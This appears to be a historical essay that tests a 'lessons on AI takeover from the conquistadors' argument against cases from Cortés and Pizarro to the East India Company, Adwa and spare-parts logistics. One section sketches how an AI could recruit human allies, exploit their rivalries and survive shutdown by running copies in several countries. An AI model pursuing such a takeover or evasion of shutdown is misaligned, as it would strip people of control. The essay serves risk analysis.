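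Kokotajlo gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors for the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side. These estimates are rough, and the Spanish chroniclers behind such figures had reasons to exaggerate. But even with the lowest estimate of allies, only about one in eighty soldiers on Cortés's side was Spanish. The two sides in this deciding battle were broadly similar in size.

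Cortés gained more allies as he succeeded. Chalco, one of his allies, raided the lakeside towns that still supported Tenochtitlan. In Fitch's *Cortes Gains More Indian Allies* (2004), another extract from the letter, Cortés describes how these towns asked him to stop the raids. He asked them for canoes, warriors and huts to keep his men dry in the rainy season, and they provided all three, along with fish and cherries. Tenochtitlan depended on food and drinking water from outside. It lost both as its neighbours changed sides and the brigantines patrolled the lake, and it surrendered in August 1521 after less than three months of siege.

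### Peru: a hostage and a civil war

*Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) reports that about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled 8 to 10 million people. The Incas, roughly one percent of the population, had already built a system for governing the rest, with roads, storehouses, local lords and compulsory labour. Pizarro arrived with 168 men as a civil war was ending. Atahualpa, the military governor of Quito in the north, had just defeated and captured his brother Huascar, the recognised ruler in Cuzco.

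In November 1532 Pizarro captured Atahualpa in the town of Cajamarca. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (Covey, 2019) argues that this was an ambush under cover of diplomacy rather than a battle. Pizarro had offered to fight Atahualpa's enemies for him, and Atahualpa had offered the Spaniards maize beer, which to the Incas made them his subjects. Atahualpa came to the meeting with an unarmed bodyguard that sang and swept the road, while many of his veterans waited in camp. The Spaniards, who had spent the night in terror, rode out of the surrounding buildings and massacred his attendants.

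Holding Atahualpa gave Pizarro safety and money. For months Atahualpa kept his court and gave orders from captivity, and his subjects filled one large room with gold and two with silver as his ransom. Meanwhile, Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, arrived with about 150 more men, and reports of the gold later drew many others. The Spaniards then executed Atahualpa and crowned an Inca prince acceptable to the nobles of Cuzco, which let them march on the capital as friends of Huascar's party.

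Other peoples joined the Spanish for their own reasons. The Cañari, who had suffered badly at the hands of Atahualpa's army, sent thousands of warriors with the Spanish captain who took Quito. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight books on the conquests, takes this detail from the historian George Lovell.

In 1536 the Spaniards' arrangement with the Inca nobility broke down. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as ruler, escaped, raised an army of many tens of thousands and besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cuzco. His forces trapped four columns of Spanish reinforcements in mountain passes where horses were of little use, and wiped them out. But he could not retake the city, because Andean auxiliaries fought beside the Spaniards there, many of his soldiers had to go home to plant their fields, and Almagro returned from Chile with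 another army. The Spaniards could survive without their puppet ruler, but they still relied on other Andean groups and on men from outside Peru. Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, a remote region where an Inca state held out until 1572.

### Taking over tribute and labour

After each victory, the conquerors needed a regular income. They got it mainly through the encomienda, a grant that entitled a Spaniard to tribute and labour from a particular community. In return, he was supposed to protect its people and have them taught Christianity. The community's lord usually collected the goods and chose the workers, much as he had done for Aztec or Inca rulers. In Mexico, Spanish officials consulted Aztec tribute lists to learn what each province could supply.

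In Peru the Spaniards also adapted the mita, a labour draft under which communities had taken turns working for the Inca state. In the 1570s the viceroy Francisco de Toledo used it to send about 13,000 men a year to the silver mines of Potosí, where conditions were far worse than in most Inca service. The silver helped pay for Spain's wars in Europe. The Spanish crown thus gained income from institutions that it could not have built from across the Atlantic in a few years.

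Conquered peoples also provided soldiers for the next conquest. Dyck, citing Lovell, reports that Tlaxcalans and other Nahuatl speakers far outnumbered the Spaniards in the invasion of Guatemala in the 1520s. Some came from Tenochtitlan, the enemy capital only a few years earlier.

### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Europeans brought smallpox to the Americas and had often acquired immunity to it in childhood. Barnett argued that smallpox set off the Inca civil war by killing the ruler Huayna Capac and his heir, and that it ruined the Aztec chain of command. He added that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African societies were no better armed than the Aztecs or Incas. He attributed this difference to Africans'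 immunity to Old World diseases.

Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had succeeded without help from disease. He added that Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox reached Mexico, and that the disease then killed his allies as well as his enemies. He mainly argued that if a small force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size, and disease removes 90 percent of the population, the force has still conquered a region 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people keeps less than a tenth of its power, because its government and food supply collapse too.

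Both men used a figure that is too high for the years of conquest. Estimates of a 90 percent decline usually cover a century or more and several epidemics, and Kokotajlo later suggested about 50 percent for the first epidemic. His argument from timing is stronger, but it applies only to Cortés's first period of control, which ended with his expulsion from the city. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan and killed Moctezuma's successor before Cortés returned. In a follow-up, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at above 10 percent and possibly above 50, a range wide enough to leave the question open.

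Malaria and yellow fever killed large numbers of Europeans in Africa, so Africa differed from Mexico in two ways, and comparing them does not settle the question either.

Cortés himself describes a narrower effect of smallpox, which gave him a say in choosing local rulers. When he passed through Cholula in December 1520, several of its lords had died of the disease, and the people wanted him to help appoint their successors. In Tlaxcala the leading lord had died too, and the other chiefs asked Cortés to recognise his son, a boy of twelve or thirteen. Cortés may have overstated his authority to impress the emperor. But if his account is broadly right, the disease helped him even where it killed his allies, because most Spaniards survived and could judge disputed successions.

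### Steel, horses and local politics

The military historian John Guilmartin gives more credit to Spanish arms, though not to guns. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* notes that Pizarro had only a dozen firearms, which were slow and awkward to load. Steel swords cut through quilted armour, while Inca clubs rarely killed a man in a steel helmet. Horsemen could ride down infantry in the open, and the Spaniards were used to fighting in close formation. Kokotajlo's follow-up ranks horses first, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and adds that the brigantines may have been necessary in Mexico.

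This is good evidence about battles on open ground. It explains better than cunning does how fewer than 200 Spaniards survived in Cuzco. It also weakens one of Kokotajlo's premises, because if Guilmartin is right, the technological gap was large and the conquests do not show what a modest lead can achieve. But steel did not prevent the rout at Tenochtitlan in 1520 or save the columns in the mountain passes. The Spaniards also needed labor to dig a canal and food for their army, which better weapons could not supply.

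Matthew Restall and other recent historians start from indigenous politics. Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* first appeared in 2003, now regrets the phrase "native allies", since it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards. Dyck reports that Stefan Rinke similarly regards the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamericans. The numbers at the siege support this reading, as do Cortés's letters, even though Cortés had good reason to play down his allies' role.

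Camilla Townsend, who works from histories written in Nahuatl, also treats indigenous leaders as rational political actors but gives technology more weight. In her account, they realized quite early how dangerous the newcomers' weapons were and that more Spaniards would follow. Gardiner similarly connects the explanations, arguing that Aztec rule depended on a reputation for invincibility, which Spanish weapons and disease destroyed.

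Local politics alone does not explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling Tlaxcala and not the reverse. Kokotajlo partly credits Spanish cunning, but he drew much of his later evidence from William Prescott's histories of the 1840s, and Dyck criticises the tradition Prescott founded for making brave and resourceful Europeans the main actors. A simpler answer is that the Spaniards could replace their losses from places that no one in Mexico or Peru could attack. Their allies had no such source of replacements, and were divided among themselves and dying in epidemics. Ships kept arriving after 1521, which shifted the balance further towards Spain every year.

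### What an AI would have to offer

Cortés and Pizarro brought almost no industrial base with them, apart from a few craftsmen and a shipping route. They gained one by taking over farms, porters, builders and tax systems that already worked. An AI system, or a small group using one, might try to do the same, but it would succeed only if the people who run the existing factories kept working.

The conquests suggest several reasons people might help an AI. Tlaxcala wanted help against an enemy it could not beat alone, so a government losing a war might accept an AI's weapons designs or battle plans on similar terms. The lakeside towns wanted protection from their neighbours. Chalco, according to an editor's note in *Letters of Cortes*, was waiting to see which side was stronger, so a reputation for winning could attract helpers on its own. Atahualpa believed he was gaining a subject, and an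 AI's helpers might likewise think they were its customers or employers. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advised side wins and its advisers become the real rulers. The AIs would then use the people who obey them against those who do not.

An AI has an easier start than Cortés in one respect, since companies already supply AI systems with chips, electricity and repairs for profit, without having to be conquered first. A human group with a powerful AI could also sign contracts, own land and promise people positions in a future government. But its members could fall out, as Pizarro's did. Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541.

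Local allies can also turn against the people they helped. The people of Tenochtitlan, who had hosted the Spaniards, attacked them in 1520, and Manco Inca later rebelled against the Spaniards who had crowned him. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya first fought alongside the Spaniards and later led two uprisings against them. The Spaniards survived each time because they had other allies or reinforcements from outside. An AI with copies running for several companies in different countries might likewise survive losing the support of any one company, but whoever controlled the power supply could shut down an AI that ran in a single data centre.

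The best time for Tlaxcala to abandon Cortés was July 1520, when he arrived there with a few hundred wounded men. The Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl the Younger wanted to side with the Aztecs against him. Other leaders knew how Cortés had treated Moctezuma, but they overruled Xicotencatl because they still considered Tenochtitlan the greater danger. Tlaxcala fared better than most of Cortés's allies, keeping its own government and escaping the encomienda, but it had to accept Spanish rule and pay tribute. After Tenochtitlan fell, no power remained in central Mexico that Tlaxcala could have joined against Spain. People who depended on an AI might face the same problem if each group feared its human rivals more than the AI.

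An AI's suppliers would have more bargaining power than the Tlaxcalans had with Cortés. He needed maize, porters, canoes and warriors, and when one town refused him he could get them from the next. An AI needs advanced chips and the machines that make them, which only a few firms can supply, so it could not simply turn to another supplier if one refused.

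## Revenue, supply lines and failure in colonial wars

Cortés and Pizarro both won, so their careers alone cannot show what an expedition needed to win. Kokotajlo rejected this objection in his post, writing that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, that the Americas contained no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones, and that there was no second Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to fail to conquer. He was less sure later in 2020, when he was asked about failures after a talk. He guessed in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

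The guess is closer to the historical record than the post. In 1526, for example, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 colonists to the Atlantic coast of North America, and only about 150 came back.

### Spanish failures in the Americas

Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, led another expedition in 1528. According to Cartwright (1998), in *The Adventures of Cabeza de Vaca*, he reached the west coast of Florida with 400 men and 80 horses. He then left his ships and marched inland with most of his men, mistakenly believing that a Spanish settlement on the Mexican side of the Gulf was only a few days away. Each man carried two pounds of biscuit and half a pound of bacon, which lasted a week. The town they had expected to be rich had only forty thatched huts and a small store of maize. Local archers, whose arrows could pierce Spanish armour, picked off stragglers.

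When the Spaniards got back to the coast, they could not find their ships. They built five barges, killing a horse every third day for food and melting down stirrups, spurs and crossbows to make nails and saws. As American Heritage points out, they were giving up their best weapons to build the boats. About 250 men put to sea and about 80 reached the Texas coast, where hunger and disease killed most of them that winter. Four reached Mexico City on foot in 1536.

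Hernando de Soto is a better test of Kokotajlo's argument because he had been one of Pizarro's captains and knew how Pizarro had won. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *European Exploration and Colonial Period* reports that de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with 513 soldiers, their servants and 237 horses. As in Peru, he took local rulers hostage and made their people supply food and porters.

In October 1540 the chief Tascalusa trapped de Soto inside the fortified town of Mabila. The Spaniards fought their way out, burned the town and killed thousands. The number of Spanish dead is uncertain. Participants counted about 20, one National Park Service account gives 40, and another, *De Soto Expedition*, gives 200. The Spaniards also lost 50 horses and much of their food and clothing. The abstract of *An Account of the Battle of Mabila, by an Eyewitness* (2009) calls the battle a decisive blow to Spanish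 plans for the region, because all the proof of the region's wealth burned with the baggage. Ships with fresh supplies were waiting on the coast about six days away, but de Soto feared that his men would desert, so he hid this from them and marched inland.

That winter de Soto stayed among the Chickasaw and demanded 200 porters. The Chickasaw set fire to his camp instead, killing 12 Spaniards and 59 horses, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Hernando de Soto's Expedition to La Florida (1539-1542)*. De Soto died of a fever in 1542. His men could find no way to support an army, so they built boats and left. The National Park Service estimates that 311 of about 700 people survived.

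Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, argue that even a slight military advantage was decisive against technologically isolated societies. But Narváez and de Soto failed in North America with much the same weapons as Cortés, against peoples as isolated as those of Mexico, so the advantage cannot have been sufficient. Neither man found a state to take over. The chiefdoms stored maize and could provide porters, but each controlled only a small area, so de Soto had to take a new hostage every few weeks. He also found no silver or gold that might have attracted reinforcements, as Atahualpa's ransom did in Peru.

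The Spaniards had settlements and supplies in southern Chile and still lost. In 1550 Pedro de Valdivia began pushing into the land of the Mapuche, who had no king or capital, and over the next few years he founded several towns south of the Biobío river. Lautaro, a Mapuche who had worked as Valdivia's groom and knew how horses tired, ambushed him in 1553 by attacking in relays. Valdivia and all of his roughly 50 horsemen died. The Mapuche later built up their own cavalry. After they killed another governor in 1598, they destroyed or emptied all seven Spanish towns south of the river within about six years.

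Spain kept a standing army on the Mapuche frontier, which Peru's treasury funded because Chile could not. In 1641 Spanish negotiators accepted the Biobío River as a border, and no outside government controlled the Mapuche lands until the Chilean republic occupied them between 1861 and 1883. The Mapuche had no single ruler whose surrender would have bound the rest, and their region produced too little revenue to justify conquering it one valley at a time.

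These cases contradict Kokotajlo's general statement about conquistadors, but he is still right that Spaniards conquered both of the large American empires they attacked. This suggests that a large, centralised state could be easier to conquer than a poor and divided region, because it already had a system for collecting food, labour and taxes.

### Portugal's ports in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque, the third of Kokotajlo's conquerors, took Goa on the west coast of India in 1510, Melaka on the Malay Peninsula in 1511 and Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf in 1515. Portugal held ports, forts and small coastal districts in India, though Kokotajlo said in his talk that a map of its territory there had amazed him. The sultans and kings inland kept nearly all the land and people. There were probably never more than 10,000 Portuguese men in the whole region at one time.

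De Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, explains how so few Portuguese could keep their positions in Asia. Their ships carried heavy guns, which most Asian merchant vessels could not withstand. A coastal fort could therefore get food and men by sea while an enemy besieged it by land. Rulers of trading cities such as Cochin also allied with Portugal against their neighbours. In 1504 about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's small army held off an attack from Calicut. Chroniclers put the attacking force at 80,000 men, but de Jesus accepts an estimate of at most 5,000. Portuguese captains also used their control of the sea to raise money, by making merchants buy passes and pay duties at Portuguese ports.

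The advantage did not extend far inland. In 1547 the governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men near Broach to face the sultan of Gujarat, who had about 5,000, with cavalry, field guns and elephants. When the Gujaratis retreated, Castro chased them but turned back when he realised that they were drawing him away from his boats. The sultan would not fight beside the river. De Jesus concludes that by then there was almost no technological gap on land. In 1546 a Portuguese official had complained that kingdoms around Cochin had more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannon.

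Castro could also put pressure on the sultanate of Bijapur, next to Goa, through trade. Bijapur needed horses from the Persian Gulf for its cavalry and sulphur for its gunpowder, and the Portuguese controlled the imports. Castro used this control to bargain for peace. The Portuguese were the technologically stronger side, but this power came from their neighbour's dependence on imports.

At Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, Albuquerque had neither a fort nor an ally. He arrived in March 1513 with about 20 ships, 1,700 Portuguese and 800 to 1,000 Indian auxiliaries. *All the wealth of the world will be in your hands*, a study of his letters, describes the attack. The men had to wade ashore far from the walls, and their gunpowder got wet. Their ladders were too short and broke when too many soldiers climbed at once. About fifty got over the wall, but the defenders had blocked the streets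 with barricades and guns. Portuguese sources put the dead at 40, Italian ones at 160 and Arab ones at about 200.

Albuquerque could not simply try again, because food and water were running low and he knew he could besiege the city for 15 days at most. The winds that could carry him into the Red Sea were also about to change. He left after little more than a week, so Portugal never closed the old spice route through Egypt. D'Alos-Moner (2012), in *Conquistadores, Mercenaries, and Missionaries*, calls the whole Red Sea a failed Portuguese conquest, a counterexample to Kokotajlo's remark that there were no other Indian Oceans to fail at conquering.

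Portugal suffered its worst defeat closer to home, in Morocco in 1578. Sixteen years earlier, the garrison of Mazagan, a Portuguese fortress on the Moroccan coast, had beaten off a far larger army while ships brought reinforcements. In 1578 King Sebastian marched inland with about 17,000 men, many of them mercenaries, to support a deposed sultan who brought few followers. The ruling sultan, Abd al-Malik, had a larger army with plenty of cavalry, firearms and cannon. At Alcácer Quibir his forces killed about 8,000 of the invaders and captured most of the rest. Sebastian died childless, and within two years the king of Spain had taken his throne. Sebastian had no lead in weapons and little support from his ally, and he had left behind the ships that made his smaller garrisons so hard to defeat.

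### Defeats by Asian powers

The English East India Company, a private company with its own ships and soldiers, went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686 over duties and trading rights. It sent about ten warships and several hundred soldiers to Bengal. This force could seize Mughal ships, but on land the Mughals drove the English out of Bengal and closed their trading posts elsewhere. In 1689 Sidi Yaqub, an admiral in Mughal service, landed on Bombay and besieged the Company's fort there for more than a year. The Company had to ask the emperor Aurangzeb for pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees before he let it trade again. Its income came from trade that he could stop at any time, and it had no Indian ally strong enough to distract him.

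The Dutch East India Company did worse in Taiwan, where it had ruled a colony since 1624. In 1661 Zheng Chenggong, a Chinese commander known in Europe as Koxinga, landed with about 25,000 men to face about 1,200 Dutch soldiers. Early on, 240 Dutch musketeers marched out against several thousand Chinese troops, expecting them to run at the first volleys. The Chinese stood firm, and about half of the musketeers died. Many Chinese settlers and indigenous villages went over to Zheng.

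Fort Zeelandia, the main Dutch fortress, had the angled bastions of modern European design and held out for nine months. Its weakness was its distance from the nearest Dutch headquarters, at Batavia (now Jakarta). Ships normally sailed between the two with the seasonal winds. A relief force of ten ships and 700 men arrived in August 1661, failed to break the siege and left. The garrison surrendered in February 1662.

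### Sharman's argument and the replies

The international relations scholar J. C. Sharman argues from such cases in *Empires of the weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. In his view, they expanded because disease weakened their opponents in the Americas, because they deferred to strong Asian and African rulers, and because those rulers cared mostly about land and left the sea to them. His earlier article *Myths of military revolution* adds that the large armies and new tactics credited with Europe's rise were absent from its overseas expeditions, which depended heavily on local allies.

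In *Empires of the Weak*, Sharman contrasts European sea empires with the land empires of the Ottomans, Mughals and Qing. According to Gordon's review, the land empires lasted for centuries, while the European ones, especially those run by states, lasted for decades. The comparison depends on what counts as an empire, because Portugal dominated the sea routes for about a century but governed Goa until 1961.

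De Jesus accepts most of this and agrees with Sharman that the Portuguese succeeded by holding coastal strongpoints among divided states. But he shows that Albuquerque and Castro used European formations of pikemen and gunners, which Sharman says hardly ever happened outside Europe. Subrahmanyam and Parker had earlier argued that the artillery fortress was the one European asset that worked everywhere. They agree with Sharman about open battle. The Mughals had guns and steel swords, they write, so 168 men could not have brought them down as Pizarro's 168 brought down the Incas.

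Philip Hoffman, an economic historian, takes the opposite view to Sharman's. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that constant war among European rulers drove them to improve guns and warships faster than anyone else. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Europeans had a real lead at sea, which let them supply forts and choose where to attack, but before about 1750 they had no comparable lead on land in Asia, so they gained a string of ports. Sharman is right that some Asian rulers did not contest the sea, but the lead still had military value because it allowed ships to relieve the garrisons at Diu and Mazagan.

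His argument fits the late eighteenth century less well. By the 1790s the East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state, and it used that money and British naval power to defeat Mysore, one of the best-armed kingdoms in India.

### How the East India Company gained a base

Seventy years after losing to Aurangzeb, the Company took control of Bengal. The Mughal empire had broken up by then. Bengal's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, had enemies at court, including Mir Jafar, one of his commanders, and the Jagat Seths, a banking family that handled much of the province's revenue. Robert Clive, the Company's commander, joined their plot against him. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, two thirds of them Indian, and the nawab had about 50,000. Most of the nawab's army stood aside, and Clive won, losing about 20 men. Mir Jafar became nawab and in return paid about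 £2.5 million to the Company and £234,000 to Clive.

The Company gained more from a much harder battle at Buxar in 1764. After it won, the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces with well over 20 million people. Clive set out the expected accounts in lakhs (units of 100,000) in a letter to the directors in September 1765.

| | Lakhs of rupees a year |
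|---|---|
| Expected revenue | 250 |
| Civil and military costs | 60 |
| Allowance to the nawab | 42 |
| Tribute to the emperor | 26 |
| Left for the Company | 122 |

The remainder was worth about £1.65 million. Before Plassey the Company had bought most of its Indian cloth with silver shipped from Europe. Now it could use Bengal's taxes to buy cloth and pay an army. Its forces in India grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to about 154,000 in 1805, the great majority of them Indian soldiers known as sepoys.

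The East India Company collected taxes after the harvest but had to pay its soldiers every month. Indian bankers lent it money against future revenue and sent funds to armies in the field through bills of exchange, written orders that a partner firm in another city would pay. The Company's debts in India roughly doubled during the wars of 1798 to 1805, and it could borrow so much because lenders trusted Bengal's revenue to repay them.

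Money became more important as the lead in weapons shrank. By 1803 the Marathas, the Company's strongest Indian rivals, had infantry drilled by European officers and good artillery. At Assaye that year they inflicted about 1,600 casualties on a Company army of fewer than 10,000. The Company still won the war, partly by offering pensions to British officers who left Maratha service.

Kokotajlo's talk describes military takeover as starting small and using the allies gained in each victory to win the next. The East India Company, a private firm, fits that description better than any conquistador, but it also relied on the British state. The Royal Navy helped it recover Calcutta before Plassey, and in 1773 the British government lent it £1.4 million to keep it from bankruptcy.

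### The rebellion of 1857

By 1857 the Company ruled or supervised nearly all of India with about 45,000 European soldiers and well over 200,000 Indian ones. In May, sepoys at Meerut killed their officers and marched to Delhi. They believed the cartridges for a new rifle carried cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. They also had complaints about pay, status and the annexation of Awadh, where many of them came from. The mutiny spread through the Bengal Army, and only about a dozen of its 74 regular infantry regiments escaped mutiny or disbandment.

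The Company lost its soldiers, its tax offices and its roads across much of northern India at once, and the rebels had the weapons and training it had given them. It survived because it kept other parts of its base. The armies of Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, Nepal sent troops, and officials in the Punjab recruited Sikhs and others who disliked the Bengal sepoys. More than half the men who retook Delhi in September were Indian. British reinforcements also came by sea, including troops on their way to a war in China.

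After the mutiny, the British government abolished the Company's rule and governed India directly for another 90 years. It raised the proportion of British soldiers to at least one for every two Indian soldiers in Bengal and kept most of the artillery in British hands. These precautions reduced the danger of another mutiny, but they raised costs and still left most of the army Indian.

### Steamers, quinine and railways

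In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that nineteenth-century technology made conquest cheap in places where it had been too costly. He considers entering a region, defeating its people and tying it to the imperial economy separately, because different inventions mattered for each.

Steamers helped Europeans move inland. Sailing warships could control a coast but had trouble going far up a river. In the Opium War of 1839–42, shallow steamers such as the East India Company's *Nemesis* towed British ships up the Yangtze to the Grand Canal, which carried much of Beijing's grain. China made peace soon afterwards. A small fleet could force a peace because it attacked a chokepoint in the capital's supply line.

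In tropical Africa, disease had been a greater obstacle than armies. When Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger in 1832, only 9 of 48 Europeans returned. On a similar voyage in 1854, William Baikie gave his crew quinine every day to prevent malaria, and all 12 Europeans returned. Quinine supplies depended on bark from the Andes until British and Dutch botanists smuggled out seeds and started plantations in India and Java.

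Breech-loading rifles and machine guns then increased the Europeans' advantage in battle, and railways and telegraphs made it cheaper to move troops and govern. Headrick's account helps explain why Europeans controlled only small parts of Africa in 1870 but most of it by 1914. It explains less about their motives, and his later book *Power over Peoples* (2010) gives more attention to failures and to environments where a technology stopped working. Industrial invaders still used local soldiers and porters, but they could now bring far more supplies and so depended less on what they found.

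### Omdurman and Adwa

Sudan shows how much the supply line mattered. In 1883 the British officer William Hicks led about 10,000 Egyptian soldiers and camp followers, with modern rifles and artillery, against the forces of Muhammad Ahmad, a religious leader known as the Mahdi. Hicks's column marched into dry country and ran short of water, and the Mahdists killed nearly everyone in it. The Mahdists took Khartoum in 1885 and ruled Sudan for the next 13 years.

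Herbert Kitchener, who commanded the Egyptian army, built a railway before he attacked again. From January 1897 his engineers laid 230 miles of track across the desert in northern Sudan to bypass a long bend and rapids in the Nile, drilling for water as they went. They finished that stretch in ten months and then extended the line up the river. Trains carried food, ammunition and even gunboats in sections. In *The River War* (1899), Winston Churchill, who fought in the campaign, put its total cost at about 2.35 million Egyptian pounds, about half of it (1.18 million) for railways. Egypt's treasury paid most of the total.

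At Omdurman on 2 September 1898, Kitchener had about 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, with artillery, machine guns and river gunboats. About 52,000 Mahdists, most of them armed with spears, swords or old rifles, charged across open ground. About 10,000 of them died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side. Under Lanchester's square law, a force outnumbered two to one needs weapons four times as effective to fight on equal terms. Kitchener's side killed about 200 men for each one it lost, so its smaller numbers hardly mattered. Britain and Egypt jointly governed Sudan, with Britain in control, until 1956.

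Two years earlier, an Italian army had faced a well-armed opponent at Adwa in northern Ethiopia. The emperor Menelik had spent years buying rifles and ammunition from French, Russian and other dealers, paying with ivory, gold, coffee and taxes. Italy itself had supplied some while it hoped to make him a client ruler. He brought about 40 cannon and about 100,000 men, of whom perhaps 80,000 had firearms.

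General Oreste Baratieri had about 17,700 men, 7,000 of them Eritreans, and 56 guns. The Ethiopians with firearms alone outnumbered his force by more than four to one. Under the square law, he would have needed weapons about 20 times as effective as theirs to offset those numbers, but his were at best slightly better.

Both armies were running out of food. Menelik's would probably have had to disperse within days, and Baratieri at first considered withdrawing. But his government was pressing him for a victory and his generals wanted to fight, so he advanced on the night of 29 February 1896. Bad maps separated his columns, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one by one the next day. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died and roughly 3,000 were captured. Ethiopian deaths are less certain, with estimates from 4,000 to 7,000.

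Menelik II of Ethiopia had no factories to match Italy's, but he defeated the Italians in 1896 because he could buy enough modern weapons abroad and because regional rulers, some of whom Italy had tried to win over, brought their armies to him. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. It returned in 1935 with aircraft, poison gas and several hundred thousand men, and held the country for five years.

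### Comparing the cases

| Case | Edge in weapons | Source of supply | Local support | Outcome | Length of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | Large | Ships, then tribute | Strong | Conquest | About 300 years |
| Narváez and de Soto, 1528–43 | Large | Food taken on the march | Mostly forced | Failure | None |
| Spain in southern Chile, from 1550 | Large, then shrinking | Ships and money from Peru | Partial | Loss of seven towns | About 50 years |
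| Portuguese ports, from 1510 | Large at sea, small on land | Ships and customs duties | Strong in some ports | Ports only | Hormuz 107 years, Goa 451 |
| Portugal at Aden, 1513 | Moderate | Ships' stores, about 15 days | None | Failure | None |
| Portugal in Morocco, 1578 | None | Carried overland | Weak | Army destroyed | None |
| English Company against the Mughals, 1686–90 | At sea only | Trade the Mughals could stop | Weak | Defeat and fine | None |
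| Dutch in Taiwan, 1624–62 | Small | Ships from Batavia | Lost in the siege | Surrender | 38 years |
| Britain in India, from 1757 | Moderate, then smaller | Bengal's taxes | Strong | Conquest | 190 years |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1896 | Small | Long mountain route | Eritrean troops | Defeat | None |
| Britain and Egypt in Sudan, 1898 | Very large | Railway and river | Egyptian and Sudanese troops | Conquest | 57 years |

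These cases are all famous, and several were included because they contradict Kokotajlo, so their success rate can't be used to estimate a typical expedition's odds of success. Small parties that vanished left few records. The last column measures formal rule, which is easier to date than obedience.

Hindsight affects the other columns too. Local support tends to look strong after a victory, partly because people join the side that seems to be winning. If Baratieri had won at Adwa, historians might now credit his 7,000 Eritreans. The cases also aren't independent, since de Soto had learned from Pizarro and the same English company appears twice.

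Comparing similar expeditions reduces some of these problems. Hicks and Kitchener both had modern weapons and fought the same movement, but only Kitchener had a railway. The Portuguese at Mazagan had support from ships, which Sebastian's army lacked 16 years later. The East India Company lost to a united Mughal empire and won after that empire had split and Bengal's bankers had changed sides. But these pairs differ in other ways too. Kitchener also had machine guns and a better army than Hicks, and Sebastian was attacking, while the garrison of Mazagan only had to hold its walls.

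## Keeping machines running without their makers

A good blacksmith could repair most of what a sixteenth-century soldier carried. A modern fighter aircraft has thousands of parts, many of which only one company makes, so its owner depends on that company for as long as the aircraft flies. If the company stops supporting them, the owner's aircraft will fail over time, and how quickly they fail determines how long the owner has to find a substitute.

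### Availability and cannibalisation

Engineers describe the condition of a fleet by its availability, the share of time that a machine is fit for use:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean downtime)

Downtime includes finding the fault, waiting for parts and doing the repair. Suppose a helicopter fails after every 20 days of service. If mechanics have the right part on the shelf and finish in two days, availability is 20/22, or 91 percent. If the part has to be smuggled in and the repair takes 60 days, availability is 20/80, or 25 percent. The helicopter is as reliable as before, but a fleet of 100 has 25 ready on a typical day instead of 91. Under Lanchester's square law, the fleet loses more than nine tenths of its fighting strength.

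An owner without spare parts can repair one machine with working parts from another, which mechanics call cannibalisation. According to *Military Aircraft* (2001), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, all the American armed services do this routinely.

Mechanics can keep more aircraft flying without new parts by swapping working parts between them. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft with no spares, each aircraft has ten essential parts, and each part has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year. If mechanics don't swap parts, an aircraft still flies at the end of the year only if all ten of its parts have lasted. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, so about 35 aircraft fly. If mechanics swap parts freely, they can assemble about 85 working aircraft. Roughly 90 parts of each type still work, but the number varies by type, and the scarcest type limits how many aircraft can fly.

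Without outside supply, a fleet kept running by swapping parts between machines can only shrink. The swaps also make mechanics do the same job twice, and GAO found that the extra handling can create new faults. GAO's *Army Inventory* adds that cannibalisation hides shortages, since the fleet looks healthy while its reserve of parts runs down.

If some parts still arrive, the shrinking stops at a fleet of

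N = p/u

where p is the yearly supply of the scarcest part and u is the number that each flying aircraft uses up in a year. With 40 fuel pumps a year and two used per aircraft, 20 aircraft can keep flying, whether the owner began with 30 or 300. Flying each aircraft less lowers u and so raises the number the owner can keep.

### Iran's F-14s

In the 1970s Iran was an American ally and bought the F-14 Tomcat, then one of the most advanced fighters in the world, along with its long-range Phoenix missile. According to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), Iran received 79 aircraft, ten years of spare parts and training for its pilots. After the 1979 revolution, American technicians went home and the United States stopped supplying parts. Air & Space Magazine's *Persian Cats* reports that many Iranian technicians left too, and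 that the new government jailed or killed some of those who stayed.

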